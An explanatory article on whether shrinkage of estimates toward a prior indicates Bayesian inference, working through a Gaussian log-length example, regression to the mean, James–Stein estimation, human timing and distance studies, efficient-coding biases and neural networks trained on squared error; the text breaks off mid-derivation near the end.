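# Using shrinkage toward a prior to diagnose Bayesian inference in learned systems

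## What is shrinkage toward a prior, and why does Bayesian inference produce it?

Shrinkage is the systematic pull of estimates toward a central value, so that the estimates vary less than the true values do. For example, people who judge the lengths of lines or the durations of sounds tend to overestimate the small ones and underestimate the large ones. Psychologists call this the central tendency effect, and reports of it go back at least to 1910. Statisticians shrink estimates deliberately to lower their average error. Bayesian inference usually produces shrinkage too. It uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to combine noisy evidence with prior expectations. Researchers who find shrinkage in a person, an animal or a trained neural network (a program that learns a task from examples) therefore often take it as a sign of Bayesian inference.

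Whether shrinkage toward a prior indicates Bayesian inference depends on what else could produce it and on what "Bayesian" means when applied to a system. Working through the simplest case in full makes both questions easier to address.

Suppose a worker sorts firewood and judges the length of each log by eye. The worker has handled thousands of logs from one supplier, and their lengths follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the worker has learned this distribution, it is the worker's *prior*, the probability distribution over lengths held before looking at the next log. A glance at that log gives an impression of its length, say 70 cm. Impressions from repeated glances at the same log would scatter around its true length with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The *likelihood* is how probable an impression of 70 cm would be under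 each possible true length. It is high for a true length of 68 cm and very low for 50 cm, because the impression would then be four standard deviations too long.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution over lengths given the glance. The posterior is a whole distribution, but the worker has to call out one number. The best number depends on the *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each possible error. It is the mean of the posterior if the penalty grows with the square of the error, the median if the penalty grows in proportion to the error, and the peak if every error gets the same penalty, however small the error.

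### The Gaussian case

Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022), in *Bayesian models of perception and action*, work through this model with a listener who locates a sound, and the same algebra serves for logs. Write s for the true length, x for the impression, μ for the prior mean, σₛ for the prior's standard deviation and σ for that of the noise. The impression is the true length plus an error that averages zero:

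x = s + noise

Multiplying two bell curves means adding their exponents, so

posterior of s ∝ exp[ −(x − s)² / 2σ² − (s − μ)² / 2σₛ² ]

The exponent is quadratic in s, which makes the posterior another bell curve. Its peak lies where the slope of the exponent is zero, that is, where (x − s)/σ² = (s − μ)/σₛ². Solving for s gives the estimate, ŝ:

ŝ = w·x + (1 − w)·μ, with w = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ²)

The mean, median and peak of a bell curve coincide, so all three loss functions give this same estimate. If the posterior were skewed, they would give different estimates.

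The weights are proportional to *precision*, the inverse of variance. The worker's glance has a precision of 1/25, or 0.04, and the prior has a precision of 1/100, or 0.01. The glance therefore gets four times the weight of the prior, so w is 0.8 and 1 − w is 0.2. An impression of 70 cm yields an estimate of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 cm. Precisions add, so the posterior has a precision of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm, smaller than the glance's 5 cm and the prior's 10 cm.

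An experimenter who watches the worker cannot see the impressions, only the logs and the answers. To predict those, fix the true length and average over many glances. The impressions average out to s, and so

average estimate = w·s + (1 − w)·μ

average bias = (1 − w)(μ − s)

as the textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* also derives. A log that is truly 70 cm long gets an average estimate of 66, and one of 30 cm gets 34. If the experimenter plots average estimates against true lengths, the points fall on a line whose *regression slope* is w, here 0.8, and the line crosses the diagonal at the prior mean.

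The spread of the worker's answers doesn't directly show how uncertain the worker is. Ma and colleagues count mixing up answers and beliefs among the biggest confusions in Bayesian modelling. For the 70 cm log, the answers have a standard deviation of 4 cm (0.8 × 5), while the worker's uncertainty after any one glance is 4.5 cm. The gap widens with more noise. As σ grows without limit, uncertainty rises to the full width of the prior, but the answers stop varying because the worker says 50 every time. The distribution of all the answers doesn't match the prior either. Across the whole woodpile, the true lengths have a standard deviation of 10 cm and the answers have one of about 8.9 cm.

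The weight w depends only on the ratio of the two variances. If dusk doubles the noise to 10 cm, w drops to 0.5 and the average estimate for the 70 cm log is 60 cm. At a noise of 20 cm, the average estimate is 54 cm. w also falls if the logs vary less in length. Halving the prior's standard deviation in good light brings it down to 0.5 as well. Given the noise and the spread of the stimuli, the Bayesian account therefore predicts the value of the slope, not just that it is below 1, and how it should change when either of them changes.

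### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

It may seem odd to call a procedure optimal when it gets long logs wrong in the same direction every time. The worker could avoid the bias by reporting the raw impression, which is right on average for every log (statisticians call it the maximum-likelihood estimate). But bias is only one part of the error. For a given true length,

mean squared error = bias² + variance

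and shrinkage trades a little of the first for a larger saving in the second. The raw impression has no bias and a variance of 25. The shrunken estimate has a variance of 0.8² × 25 = 16, plus a squared bias that depends on the log.

| True length (cm) | Average shrunken estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Error, shrunken | Error, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| 60 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
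| 65 | 62 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 70 | 66 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 25 |
| 80 | 74 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 25 |

For the 70 cm log, the Bayesian estimate is less accurate on average than the raw impression. It is more accurate for logs between 35 and 65 cm, which make up about 87% of the woodpile. Averaged over all logs, the squared bias is 0.2² × 100 = 4, which brings the overall squared error to 20, against 25 for the raw impression. Ma and colleagues show the same effect in a million simulated cases with a prior standard deviation of 8 and a noise standard deviation of 4, where the error also falls by a fifth, from 16 to 12.8. The improvement depends on the mix of logs in the woodpile. A worker who received only 70 cm logs would be more accurate on average using the raw impression than shrinking it toward 50 cm.

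Shrinkage can reduce error even when the weight is only roughly right. If a worker gives the impression some other weight a, and the mean of 50 the rest, the overall error is 25a² + 100(1 − a)². For every a between 0.6 and 1, this is below 25, the error from using the impression alone. Weighting the impression and the mean equally (a = 0.5) shrinks too far and raises the error to 31.25. Even so, as Ma and colleagues point out, a Bayesian who wrongly believed the noise to be as large as the spread of the logs would use exactly these equal weights. Many rules of thumb can similarly be redescribed as correct inference from a mistaken assumption.

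The simple pull toward the prior mean also depends partly on the Gaussian assumptions. *The Bayesian brain* discusses human judgements that are biased away from the prior. People judge the smaller of two objects of equal mass to be heavier, although larger objects are usually heavier, and their judgements of orientation can also be biased away from the prior. Such biases can be consistent with Bayesian inference. The woodpile example assumed the same noise for every length. If a system instead encodes common values more precisely than rare ones, its noise varies across the scale and the likelihood becomes asymmetric, which can push estimates away from the common values. *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder* (2021) traces the bias of the posterior mean to two terms, one for how the prior changes along the scale and one for how the precision of the encoding changes. When the encoding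 is efficient, these terms oppose each other, and the sign of the bias depends on what the encoding is optimised for.

If a system reports the posterior mean and its prior and noise model are correct, its estimates may be repelled from the prior over part of the range, but never on the whole. The true values in the cases that receive a given estimate then average to that estimate, so the covariance of estimates with true values equals the variance of the estimates. The slope of the best-fit line of estimates against true values is therefore the variance of the estimates divided by the variance of the true values. This ratio cannot exceed 1, and in the woodpile it is 80/100. If the prior is wrong, the slope can exceed 1.

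### Regression to the mean

A pattern very similar to shrinkage also appears where nobody estimates anything. Its older name is regression to the mean, and the statistician Francis Galton described it in 1886. For *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Galton collected the heights of 930 adult children and their 205 sets of parents, multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, and averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". On average, children deviated from the population average of 68¼ inches by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did. Galton offered a causal explanation, that a child inherits partly from remoter ancestors, whose average height is close to the population's, and their contribution dilutes that of the parents.

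But Galton also read the table in the other direction. The mid-parents of an exceptionally tall man deviated from average height only one-third as much as he did. Dilution can't explain this, since parents inherit nothing from their children. Galton's explanation was that couples of middling height are so common that an exceptional man is more likely to be the unusually tall son of such a couple than the ordinary son of exceptional parents. (The two fractions differ because a mid-parent averages two people, and averages vary less than individuals.) Whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other, relative to the spread of each, regardless of which came first.

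The woodpile shows how close this comes to Bayesian shrinkage. Suppose an electronic gauge with the same 5 cm noise measures every log twice. Logs that read 70 cm the first time will read 66 cm on average the second time, even though the gauge has no prior and does not correct its readings. More of the 70 cm readings come from shorter logs that read too long than from longer logs that read too short, because logs closer to the average length are more common. The factor must again be 0.8 because Bayes' rule accounts for this same imbalance.

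Shrinkage differs from regression to the mean in two ways. The worker's shrunken estimates are less spread out than the log lengths, whereas the gauge's second readings are as spread out as its first, with a standard deviation of 11.2 cm. Regression to the mean also depends on what the gauge's readings are plotted against. The slope is 0.8 against an earlier noisy reading, but 1 against the true length, which means no regression. A slope below 1 is therefore informative about an estimator only if the horizontal axis shows true values or something very close to them.

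Stigler (1990), in *A Galtonian Perspective on Shrinkage Estimators*, uses this asymmetry to explain why shrinkage helps in statistics. Taking a reading at face value relies on the regression of readings on true values, but the task calls for the regression of true values on readings. Stigler was explaining a result from James and Stein (1961) that had startled statisticians. It concerns estimating several unrelated means at once from one noisy reading of each. With k readings of noise variance 1, where k is at least 3, multiplying every reading by 1 − (k − 2)/(sum of the squared readings) gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving the readings alone. This guarantee holds whatever the true means are and doesn't assume a prior.

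Efron (2023) writes in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* that the formula gave early justification to empirical Bayes, now a large field, in which the data set the amount of shrinkage. In the woodpile example, suppose a clerk has never seen a log but has a long list of gauge readings, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 125. If the clerk knows that gauge error contributes 25 of that variance, the logs must account for the other 100, which gives w = 100/125 = 0.8. The clerk has computed something that can be called a prior, but it would be a stretch to call it a prior expectation, since the clerk expected nothing in advance. James and Stein's guarantee doesn't even require the true values to come from a distribution.

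### What "Bayesian" can mean

In good light, the firewood worker's rule simplifies to 0.8x + 10. A child taught to "take four-fifths and add ten" would give the same answers as the worker while knowing nothing about the supply of logs. Saying that a system "is Bayesian" can therefore be a much stronger claim in some cases than in others.

The weakest version is only about outputs. A system shows *Bayes-consistent behaviour* if its answers agree with what a Bayesian observer would produce, whatever process generates them. The child qualifies, and so would a printed table of impressions and answers. The behaviour also need not be optimal. A worker who believes that the logs average 40 cm, and combines that belief with each glance by Bayes' rule, is Bayesian despite getting poor results. Unless the researcher fixes the prior in advance, many different answers will be consistent with some Bayesian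 observer.

A stronger version is that the system has learned a direct mapping from evidence to the posterior, or to its mean, without applying Bayes' rule separately to each case. This is called *amortised inference*. The system does the work during learning, and each new case then takes little computation. Ordinary training can produce such a mapping. Suppose we train a neural network on many pairs of gauge reading and true length, adjusting its parameters to reduce the squared error. The function of the reading with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, so a flexible enough network with enough examples will approach 0.8x + 10 and a mean squared error of 20. No one specifies a prior, because the network picks it up from the distribution of lengths in the training examples, and it survives only as part of the slope and constant of the learned rule. Ma and colleagues accept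 that such a network, though "nowhere overtly Bayesian", might pass all the tests researchers use to judge whether a person makes decisions in a Bayesian way.

*Explicit Bayesian computation* is the strongest version. The system holds a prior and a likelihood as separate parts and combines them by Bayes' rule when a case arrives. Suppose a new supplier delivers logs that average 30 cm, with the same spread, and says so. A system with a separate prior can replace 50 with 30 and immediately use 0.8x + 6. A network that has only the finished rule will keep adding 10 until it is trained further. However, a network trained on many suppliers, with the supplier's average as one of its inputs, could learn the adjustment as part of its mapping. Testing it on a kind of supplier it never met in training would then be more informative.

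In the Gaussian case, with noise present and a prior of finite width, a system for which any of these three claims holds will have a regression slope below 1. A researcher who observes such a slope and infers one of the claims is reasoning in the opposite direction, and the firewood worker's logic applies here too. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals. If most plausible systems shrink their estimates, whether or not they are Bayesian, a slope below 1 will barely change the odds. The child, the trained network and the explicit calculator all follow 0.8x + 10, so the slope alone cannot distinguish them, however precisely someone measures it.

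The size of the slope can be stronger evidence than its mere presence against the claim that a system weighs its evidence well. In *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation*, Alexi, Cleary and colleagues (2018) asked 103 young women to place pictures of bodies from seven size categories along a line, and found a slope of 0.68, which amounts to a prior weight of 0.32. The judgements were precise, with a standard deviation of about a third of a category. The team calculated that an ideal observer would have given the prior a weight of only 0.014, and concluded that this central tendency was not an optimal strategy. A Bayesian model could still fit the slope, but by the Gaussian formula its prior would need a standard deviation of less than one category, when that of the actual body sizes was about two.

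## Do people's estimates shrink as Bayesian inference predicts?

In many tasks, people's estimates shrink as Bayesian inference predicts. The nineteenth-century physiologist Karl von Vierordt had people reproduce durations and found the central tendency effect, in which estimates are pulled toward the mean. *Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing* describes this result as a classic example of how context biases the sense of time. In 1910 the psychologist Harry Hollingworth reported a similar pull for weight, force, area and angle size. Petzschner (2012), in *magnitude estimation in humans*, quotes his description of estimates that tend "to gravitate toward a mean magnitude". Neither Vierordt nor Hollingworth had a theory of how strong the pull should be.

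### One interval in three contexts

Maaß, de Jong and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptually plausible Bayesian inference in interval timing*, date a formal account of the effect to 2010, when Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen modelled it with Bayes' rule. In Jazayeri and Shadlen's experiment, six people saw two brief flashes, "ready" and "set", and pressed a key when they thought the same interval had passed again. In each session the intervals came from one of three ranges, each with eleven equally likely values: 494 to 847 milliseconds (ms), 671 to 1,023 ms, or 847 to 1,200 ms. A spot turned green if the response was close enough, and the tolerance kept adjusting so that this happened on about half of the trials. The main data came after practice, typically 500 trials, which gave people time to learn the range.

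All three ranges include 847 ms. It is the longest interval in the first range, the midpoint of the second and the shortest in the third. Participants' answers to a given interval shifted with the range, each time toward that range's mean. A fast or slow internal clock, or one that compressed long durations, would not explain this shift on its own, because the average answer for 847 ms would then be the same in every session.

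The bias was also stronger in the longer ranges. Timing noise grows roughly in proportion to the interval (scalar variability), so a Bayesian should rely more on the prior when intervals are long. The Gaussian formula from the firewood example gives a rough estimate of this effect. The intervals in each range have a standard deviation of about 112 ms. If a person's noise is a tenth of the interval, it is 67, 85 and 102 ms at the midpoints of the three ranges, and the formula predicts regression slopes of about 0.73, 0.63 and 0.54.

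Jazayeri and Shadlen compared three model observers. Each had the same two free parameters, one for the noise in measuring an interval and one for the noise in producing the response.

- The maximum-likelihood observer ignores the range and reports the interval that makes its measurement most probable.
- The posterior-peak observer gives the same answer unless it falls outside the range, in which case it reports the nearest end.
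- The posterior-mean observer bends its answers smoothly toward the middle as the measurement approaches either end.

The maximum-likelihood observer failed because its answers don't depend on the range. The posterior-peak observer was less biased and more variable than every participant. The posterior-mean observer matched both bias and variability well. When fitted only to the short and long ranges, it described the intermediate range equally well, which is evidence against overfitting.

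Jazayeri and Shadlen point out that the posterior peak, the posterior mean and various other Bayesian models could all have explained the bias in people's average estimates, so trial-to-trial variability was needed to tell them apart. Their successful model is a fixed curve from measurements to estimates. They found it an attractive possibility that the brain learns this curve directly, without representing a prior or a likelihood, which would make it a case of amortised inference. The good fit also does not establish that people hold a uniform prior. Maaß and colleagues argue that a prior built from past estimates should have more of its mass in the middle, because shrinkage has already drawn those estimates inward.

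### Distances and angles

In one study of path integration, the ability to keep track of one's own movement, people reproduced a distance of 10 m correctly, but in another they fell 2 m short. The studies differed mainly in the range of distances tested.

Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer studied the puzzle in 2011. They had 14 people use a joystick to travel through a virtual stone desert until the program stopped them, then try to cover the same distance again. The speed changed at random between the two legs, so timing the first leg would not help. Distances ranged from 1 to 10 m, 5 to 14 m, or 10 to 19 m. In other sessions the same people turned on the spot through 10 to 100°, 50 to 140°, or 90 to 180°.

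Petzschner reports that estimates of both distance and angle were biased toward the centre of the range being tested, and that the bias was stronger for higher ranges. Psychologists call this increase the range effect. Participants got feedback only in the first 20 of each session's 200 trials, so the bias does not depend on continued feedback. The accompanying model works on a logarithmic scale and updates its prior after every trial, which could also explain how people acquire a prior. In a second study, a verbal cue about the upcoming distance also changed people's estimates.

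These experiments support Bayesian inference much more strongly than a single slope below 1 would. The location of the pull depends on the stimuli and its strength depends on the noise, and this same pattern holds for durations, distances and angles. According to *A cerebellar mechanism for learning prior distributions of time intervals*, monkeys that do the flash task are also biased toward the mean, more so for longer intervals.

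### More noise, more shrinkage

Comparing low and high ranges varies the noise only indirectly. *The Bayesian brain* describes two studies that varied it deliberately. Xiang and colleagues (2021) showed stimuli for a shorter time, while Olkkonen and colleagues (2014) either added noise to the stimulus or put a delay between the stimulus and the judgement. Each of these changes strengthened the central tendency effect. Xiang and colleagues also found a stronger effect for larger magnitudes.

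Tonelli, Phan and Alais (2025), in *Sensory reliability takes priority over the central tendency effect*, compared vision and hearing instead. People time sounds more precisely than flashes, but they judge distances between flashes more precisely than distances between sounds. If noise drives shrinkage, estimates of duration should shrink more for flashes, and estimates of distance should shrink more for sounds. Nineteen people reproduced durations and twenty reproduced distances, and both predictions held. The differences were large, at 1.6 standard deviations for durations and 2.35 for distances.

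However, in both tasks the less reliable sense also had the larger stimuli. The intervals averaged 940 ms for flashes and 670 ms for sounds, while the distances averaged 36° for sounds and 19.5° for flashes. Some of the extra shrinkage may therefore come from the size of the stimuli. That would still fit the Bayesian account, in which estimates of larger stimuli shrink more because they are noisier, but the experiment can't separate the noise due to size from the noise due to the sense.

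Another session of the same study mixed sounds and flashes at random, and its results matched the Bayesian prediction less closely. An observer who had learned that flashes marked longer intervals than sounds would do best with a separate prior for each. One who ignored the difference would shrink every duration toward the joint mean of 805 ms. People's estimates of heard durations stayed about the same, while their estimates of seen durations shifted toward the mean of the heard ones. For distances, estimates of the heard ones shifted toward the mean of the seen ones. Tonelli and colleagues fitted four models, and the best in each task had a single prior centred on the stimuli of the more reliable sense. A prior centred on a reliability-weighted average of both senses did almost as well. None of the four gave each sense its own prior, so the comparison did not test the observer who would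 have made the smallest errors. Noise predicted well how strongly estimates shifted here, but estimates in the less reliable sense did not shift toward the mean of their own stimuli.

People may also use different priors for different kinds of magnitude. Martin, Wiener and van Wassenhove (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Accumulation in the Magnitude System*, had people judge the duration, number or total area of clouds of dots. Longer durations lowered people's estimates of number and area, but changes in number and area did not affect their estimates of duration. A single prior for all three magnitudes should produce effects in both directions, so the researchers concluded that people would need at least several priors.

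A prior could also depend on the order of the stimuli. If each stimulus tends to resemble the one before, the last stimulus predicts the next better than the overall mean does, and a Bayesian who noticed this would rely less on the mean. Willemsen, Oostwoud Wijdenes and colleagues (2026), in *Does stimulus order affect central tendency and serial dependence*, seated 24 people on a motorised sled in total darkness. The sled carried them sideways, and they then steered it back by what felt like the same distance. In half of the 260 trials the distances drifted gradually up and down (a random walk), and in the other half the same distances came in shuffled order.

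The participants apparently did not adapt to the order of the distances, although nobody had told them that it would change. A simple regression gave average prior weights of 0.26 for the drifting distances and 0.36 for the shuffled ones, a difference in the direction Bayesian inference predicts. But people's responses also lean toward the previous stimulus, which resembles the current one in a drifting sequence, so a simple regression mixes the two influences. When Willemsen and colleagues added the previous distance and the previous error to the regression, the difference disappeared, and the average prior weight across both conditions was 0.38. The estimate of the difference is not very precise (95% interval −0.07 to 0.14) because neighbouring distances in a drifting sequence differ little.

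People also differ widely in how much their estimates shrink. On the sled, individual prior weights had a standard deviation of 0.29, and expert percussionists reproduce short intervals with almost no shrinkage. People may differ because they hold different beliefs about how the stimuli arise. *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* uses data on durations, distances and angles to reject the simplest alternative, that some people have noisier senses than others. A Bayesian model can accommodate different beliefs, but it predicts an individual's slope only if there is evidence of that person's beliefs other than the slope itself.

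### Judgements that move away from the prior

Some judgements appear to shift away from the prior rather than toward it. In the size-weight illusion, which Augustin Charpentier described in 1891, the smaller of two objects with the same mass feels heavier, even though people expect it to be lighter. The illusion is hard to interpret as a test of Bayesian inference because the expectation about weight comes from a second property, size. The smaller object is also denser, and *The Bayesian brain* points to later analyses that take density into account. Whether the illusion goes against the prior may depend on whether the brain estimates weight alone or weight and density together.

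Orientation and spatial frequency are clearer cases of estimates moving away from common values. Vertical and horizontal edges are more common in everyday scenes than oblique ones, yet people tend to judge a line just off vertical as tilted further than it is. Spatial frequency is the fineness of a striped pattern, measured in stripes per degree of visual angle. In natural images, the share of each frequency s falls roughly as s to a power between −1 and −2, so low frequencies, or coarse patterns, are by far the most common. People nevertheless overestimate spatial frequency. In data that *The Bayesian brain* reproduces from Georgeson and Ruddock (1980), the overestimation grew with frequency for faint patterns and was close to zero for high-contrast ones.

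Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker offered a Bayesian explanation of such biases in 2015. It starts from efficient coding, the idea that a sensory system with limited resources should devote most of them to the values that occur most often.

Suppose a person's visual system registers a line as 5° off vertical. A line with a larger tilt is more likely to produce that error than a line with a smaller tilt, because the visual system encodes lines less precisely the further they are from vertical. The likelihood therefore has a longer tail on the side away from vertical, which shifts the posterior mean in that direction. The prior pulls the mean toward vertical, so the direction of the bias depends on which effect is larger.

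Hahn and Wei gave a general formula in 2024, which *The Bayesian brain* sets out. It has the same two terms as the result in *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder*, but it also covers other loss functions. Let p(s) be the prior and J(s) the precision with which the system encodes the value s (its Fisher information), so that 1/J(s) is roughly the variance of the noise at that value. A prime marks the rate of change as s increases. For the posterior mean, when the noise is small,

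average bias ≈ (1/J)·(log p)′ + (1/J)′

The first term, the prior term, points toward more common values and grows with the noise. The second, the encoding term, points toward values where the noise is greater, and its weight is three-quarters as large for the posterior median. In the woodpile the noise was the same for every log, so the encoding term is zero and only the pull toward 50 cm remains. The formula gives this pull as 25/100 = 0.25 of the distance to the mean. The exact value is 0.2, and the formula differs because it is an approximation for small noise.

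Wei and Stocker's efficient code makes √J proportional to p, so 1/J equals c/p² for a constant c. The prior term is then c·p′/p³ and the encoding term is −2c·p′/p³. Their sum is −c·p′/p³, which is as large as the ordinary pull toward the prior but in the opposite direction.

If researchers could choose any encoding, they could make this account fit attraction or repulsion equally well, so finding either would do little to test it. Wei and Stocker avoid this problem by tying the encoding to the prior. Researchers can also measure the encoding's precision separately, by testing how small a difference people can detect at each value.

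The formula also doesn't explain why estimates of durations and distances moved toward the centre in the experiments. If noise grows with magnitude, the encoding term should push them upward. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to scales with two ends, such as probabilities from 0 to 1, and finds a third term that pushes estimates inward and dominates near the ends. This term is a likely explanation. In the flash experiment, the noise was a tenth of the interval, so even the middle of a range was only about two or three noise standard deviations from its ends, and the third term could outweigh the other two. Natural orientations and spatial frequencies are not confined to ranges like this.

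Tong and colleagues also show that the encoding can make estimates look as if a prior had pulled them toward the middle. People overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, which resembles a central tendency effect. In data from 86 people who judged the percentage of dots of a given colour, the best-fitting model combined a flexible prior with an encoding that was most precise near 0 and 1. Repulsion from these two regions moves estimates toward the middle of the scale, even if the prior doesn't favour middling probabilities.

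### A perfect Bayesian who overestimates

One case with growing noise has an exact solution. Let the prior fall off as a power of the magnitude, p(s) ∝ s^(−a), and let the system encode the logarithm of s with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

m = log s + noise

A σ of 0.2 means that the noise is about 20% of the magnitude, whatever the magnitude is.

The calculation is easiest in terms of u = log s. A small step in u covers a stretch of s proportional to s itself, so the prior over u is proportional to e^(−au)·e^u, or e^((1−a)u). Multiplying it by the likelihood gives

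posterior of u ∝ exp[ −(m − u)² / 2σ² + (1 − a)u ]

This is a bell curve with mean m + (1 − a)σ² and standard deviation σ. The estimate is the posterior mean of s, which is the average of e^u. For a bell curve with mean M and variance σ², that average is e^(M + σ²/2), so

ŝ = exp[ m + (3/2 − a)σ² ]

An experimenter sees the average estimate over many impressions of the same stimulus. The impressions m follow a bell curve around log s, so e^m averages s·e^(σ²/2), and

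average estimate = s·exp[ (2 − a)σ² ]

With a = 1 and σ = 0.2, the average estimate is s·e^0.04, about 4% too high. Small values are the most common under this prior, so the estimates move away from the commonest values even though the observer has the right prior, the right noise model and the lowest possible expected squared error. The direction depends on how steeply the prior falls:

| a | Prior | Average estimate when the true value is 100 |
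|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flat | 108.3 |
| 1 | ∝ 1/s | 104.1 |
| 2 | ∝ 1/s² | 100.0 |
| 3 | ∝ 1/s³ | 96.1 |

For spatial frequencies in natural images, a is between 1 and 2, and over that range the bias goes from repulsion to none. The absolute size of this bias grows with both s and σ. That matches Georgeson and Ruddock's data, where overestimation rose with frequency for faint patterns and nearly vanished at high contrast.

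The direction of the bias also depends on the loss function. At a = 1 and σ = 0.2, an observer who reports the posterior median is about 2% too high on average, while one who reports the peak of the posterior over s is about 2% too low. Both hold the same beliefs after every impression, but the first appears to be repelled by the prior and the second attracted to it.

A prior proportional to 1/s needs limits, since it could not otherwise add up to 1. If the values run from 1 to 100, the observer underestimates those near 100 because its prior rules out anything larger. These underestimates balance the overestimates elsewhere, so the slope of the best-fit line over the whole range still cannot exceed 1. But an experimenter who tested this observer only on values from 5 to 40, with its prior unchanged, would find a slope of about 1.04. Bayesian inference therefore does not always produce shrinkage,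 and requiring a slope below 1 would wrongly classify this observer as non-Bayesian.

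## What else makes estimates shrink?

Several processes make estimates shrink without combining a separate prior and likelihood. Some of them reproduce the firewood worker's line, 0.8x + 10, exactly. An experimenter can tell them apart from explicit Bayesian computation only by changing something, such as the noise, the spread of the logs, the response scale or the order of the trials, and seeing how the line moves.

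### Training on squared error

A network trained to reduce its squared error approaches the posterior mean, as in the earlier gauge example. To see why, let f(x) be the length the network reports after a gauge reading of x, and consider all the logs that would produce that reading. The network's expected squared error on them has two parts:

E[(f(x) − s)² | x] = (f(x) − E[s | x])² + variance of s given x

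The cross term vanishes because the true lengths' deviations from their own mean average to zero. The network can't change the variance, so the best it can do is make the other part zero by reporting the posterior mean E[s | x], which is the average true length of the logs with that reading.

Raphan and Simoncelli (2010), in *Least squares estimation without priors or supervision*, show that a system can find the same estimate without seeing any true lengths. If the noise is Gaussian with a known variance σ², and p(x) is the distribution of the readings, the best estimate is

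ŝ(x) = x + σ² · (log p(x))′

where the prime marks the rate of change as x increases. To derive this, write p(x) as the noise curve averaged over all true lengths, and differentiate. The derivative of the noise curve brings down a factor of (s − x)/σ², so σ²p′(x) equals p(x) times the average of s − x for that reading. Dividing by p(x) and adding x gives the formula. The prior has shaped the readings, but it no longer appears in the formula. In the woodpile, the readings have a mean of 50 and a variance of 125, so the slope of log p(x) is −(x − 50)/125. Multiplying by 25 and adding x gives 0.8x + 10.

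A related result from the statistician Charles Stein lets a system measure its own error from the readings alone. If the system reports x + g(x), its mean squared error is the average of g(x)² + 2σ²g′(x) + σ². If it moves every reading a fraction b of the way toward 50, the error is 125b² − 50b + 25, which is lowest at b = 0.2, where it equals 20. A system could find the worker's rule by trying different values of b on a long list of readings.

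In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) used ordinary training to teach small networks nine tasks from perception research. The networks received noisy simulated nerve activity as input and only the correct answer as feedback. They came close to the Bayesian optimum, while models that ignored how reliable each input was did much worse in most tasks.

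Orhan and Ma trained a network to estimate a single quantity from two noisy signals. In training, both signals were weak or both were strong, but in testing they differed in strength by up to a factor of five. The network gave more weight to the stronger signal, as a Bayesian would. After only 50 training examples, its typical error was about 11% above the optimum. To test whether such a network retains information about uncertainty, Orhan and Ma also froze its internal layer and connected it to a new network that received a third signal. The new network needed information about how much uncertainty the first two signals left in order to weigh the third properly. It performed close to the optimum, so the frozen layer had kept this information, although its own training had rewarded only the best single estimate.

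A trained network can shrink its estimates more when noise rises to a level absent from its training, provided its inputs carry information about their reliability. These results therefore weaken the use of such shrinkage as evidence that a system applies Bayes' rule afresh to each case. Orhan and Ma attribute the networks' success partly to the task, since the best way of combining two signals hardly changes when both get stronger together. Such networks don't generalise to some other changes. For example, they must be retrained from scratch when the number of distractors in a visual search changes, whereas people adapt easily.

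Squared-error training is an alternative only to explicit Bayesian computation, not to amortised inference. Simoncelli (2009), in *Optimal Estimation in Sensory Systems*, points out that regression on examples implicitly relies on the same ingredients as the Bayesian solution, because the training pairs reflect both the prior and the noise.

A system can have the right slope without doing even amortised inference. Simoncelli notes that the best straight-line estimator depends only on the covariance of signal and measurement and the variance of the measurement. Suppose a supplier sends only 40 cm and 60 cm logs, in equal numbers. The mean is still 50 and the standard deviation still 10, so the best straight line is still 0.8x + 10, and a reading of 55 cm becomes 54. The posterior mean for that reading is 59.6, because a 60 cm log is about 55 times as likely to produce it as a 40 cm log. A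 system that can only fit lines would shrink its estimates here without following the posterior. If the lengths were normally distributed, the line and the posterior mean would give the same estimates.

### Shrinkage as a device for lowering error

Stein's error formula also explains why the James–Stein estimator works. With k unrelated quantities and a noise variance of 1, the total expected squared error is

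k + average of [sum of gᵢ² + 2 × sum of gᵢ′]

where gᵢ is the correction to reading i and gᵢ′ is how fast that correction changes with the reading. James and Stein's correction is −(k − 2)yᵢ/S, where yᵢ is the reading and S is the sum of all the squared readings. The squared corrections add up to (k − 2)²/S, and the rates of change add up to −(k − 2)²/S. The total error is therefore

k − (k − 2)² × average of 1/S

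which is always below k, the error of the raw readings. If ten quantities all have a true value of zero, the error falls from 10 to 2. If they lie far from zero, S is large and the gain is tiny, but it never becomes a loss.

The guarantee holds for shrinkage toward any point fixed in advance, so the choice of zero is arbitrary. The correction also makes each estimate depend on the other readings. If the batch contains a log's length, a temperature and a price, each rescaled to have the same noise, an extreme temperature reading increases S, so the log's estimate shrinks less. A Bayesian with a fixed prior for each quantity would give the same estimate for the log whatever the temperature reading. Changing the rest of the batch can therefore distinguish pooled shrinkage from a fixed prior. It would not rule out a Bayesian who believes that all the quantities come from one population and learns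 its spread from the batch.

Ridge regression is a more familiar statistical device. It fits a model to data while penalising large coefficients, by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the squared error. The simplest analogue has one unknown, the length s of a log after n glances, with a penalty for straying from 50 cm. The estimate minimises

Σ(xᵢ − s)² + λ(s − 50)²

and the solution is (n·x̄ + 50λ)/(n + λ), where x̄ is the average impression. For a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

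−Σ(xᵢ − s)²/2σ² − (s − 50)²/2σₛ²

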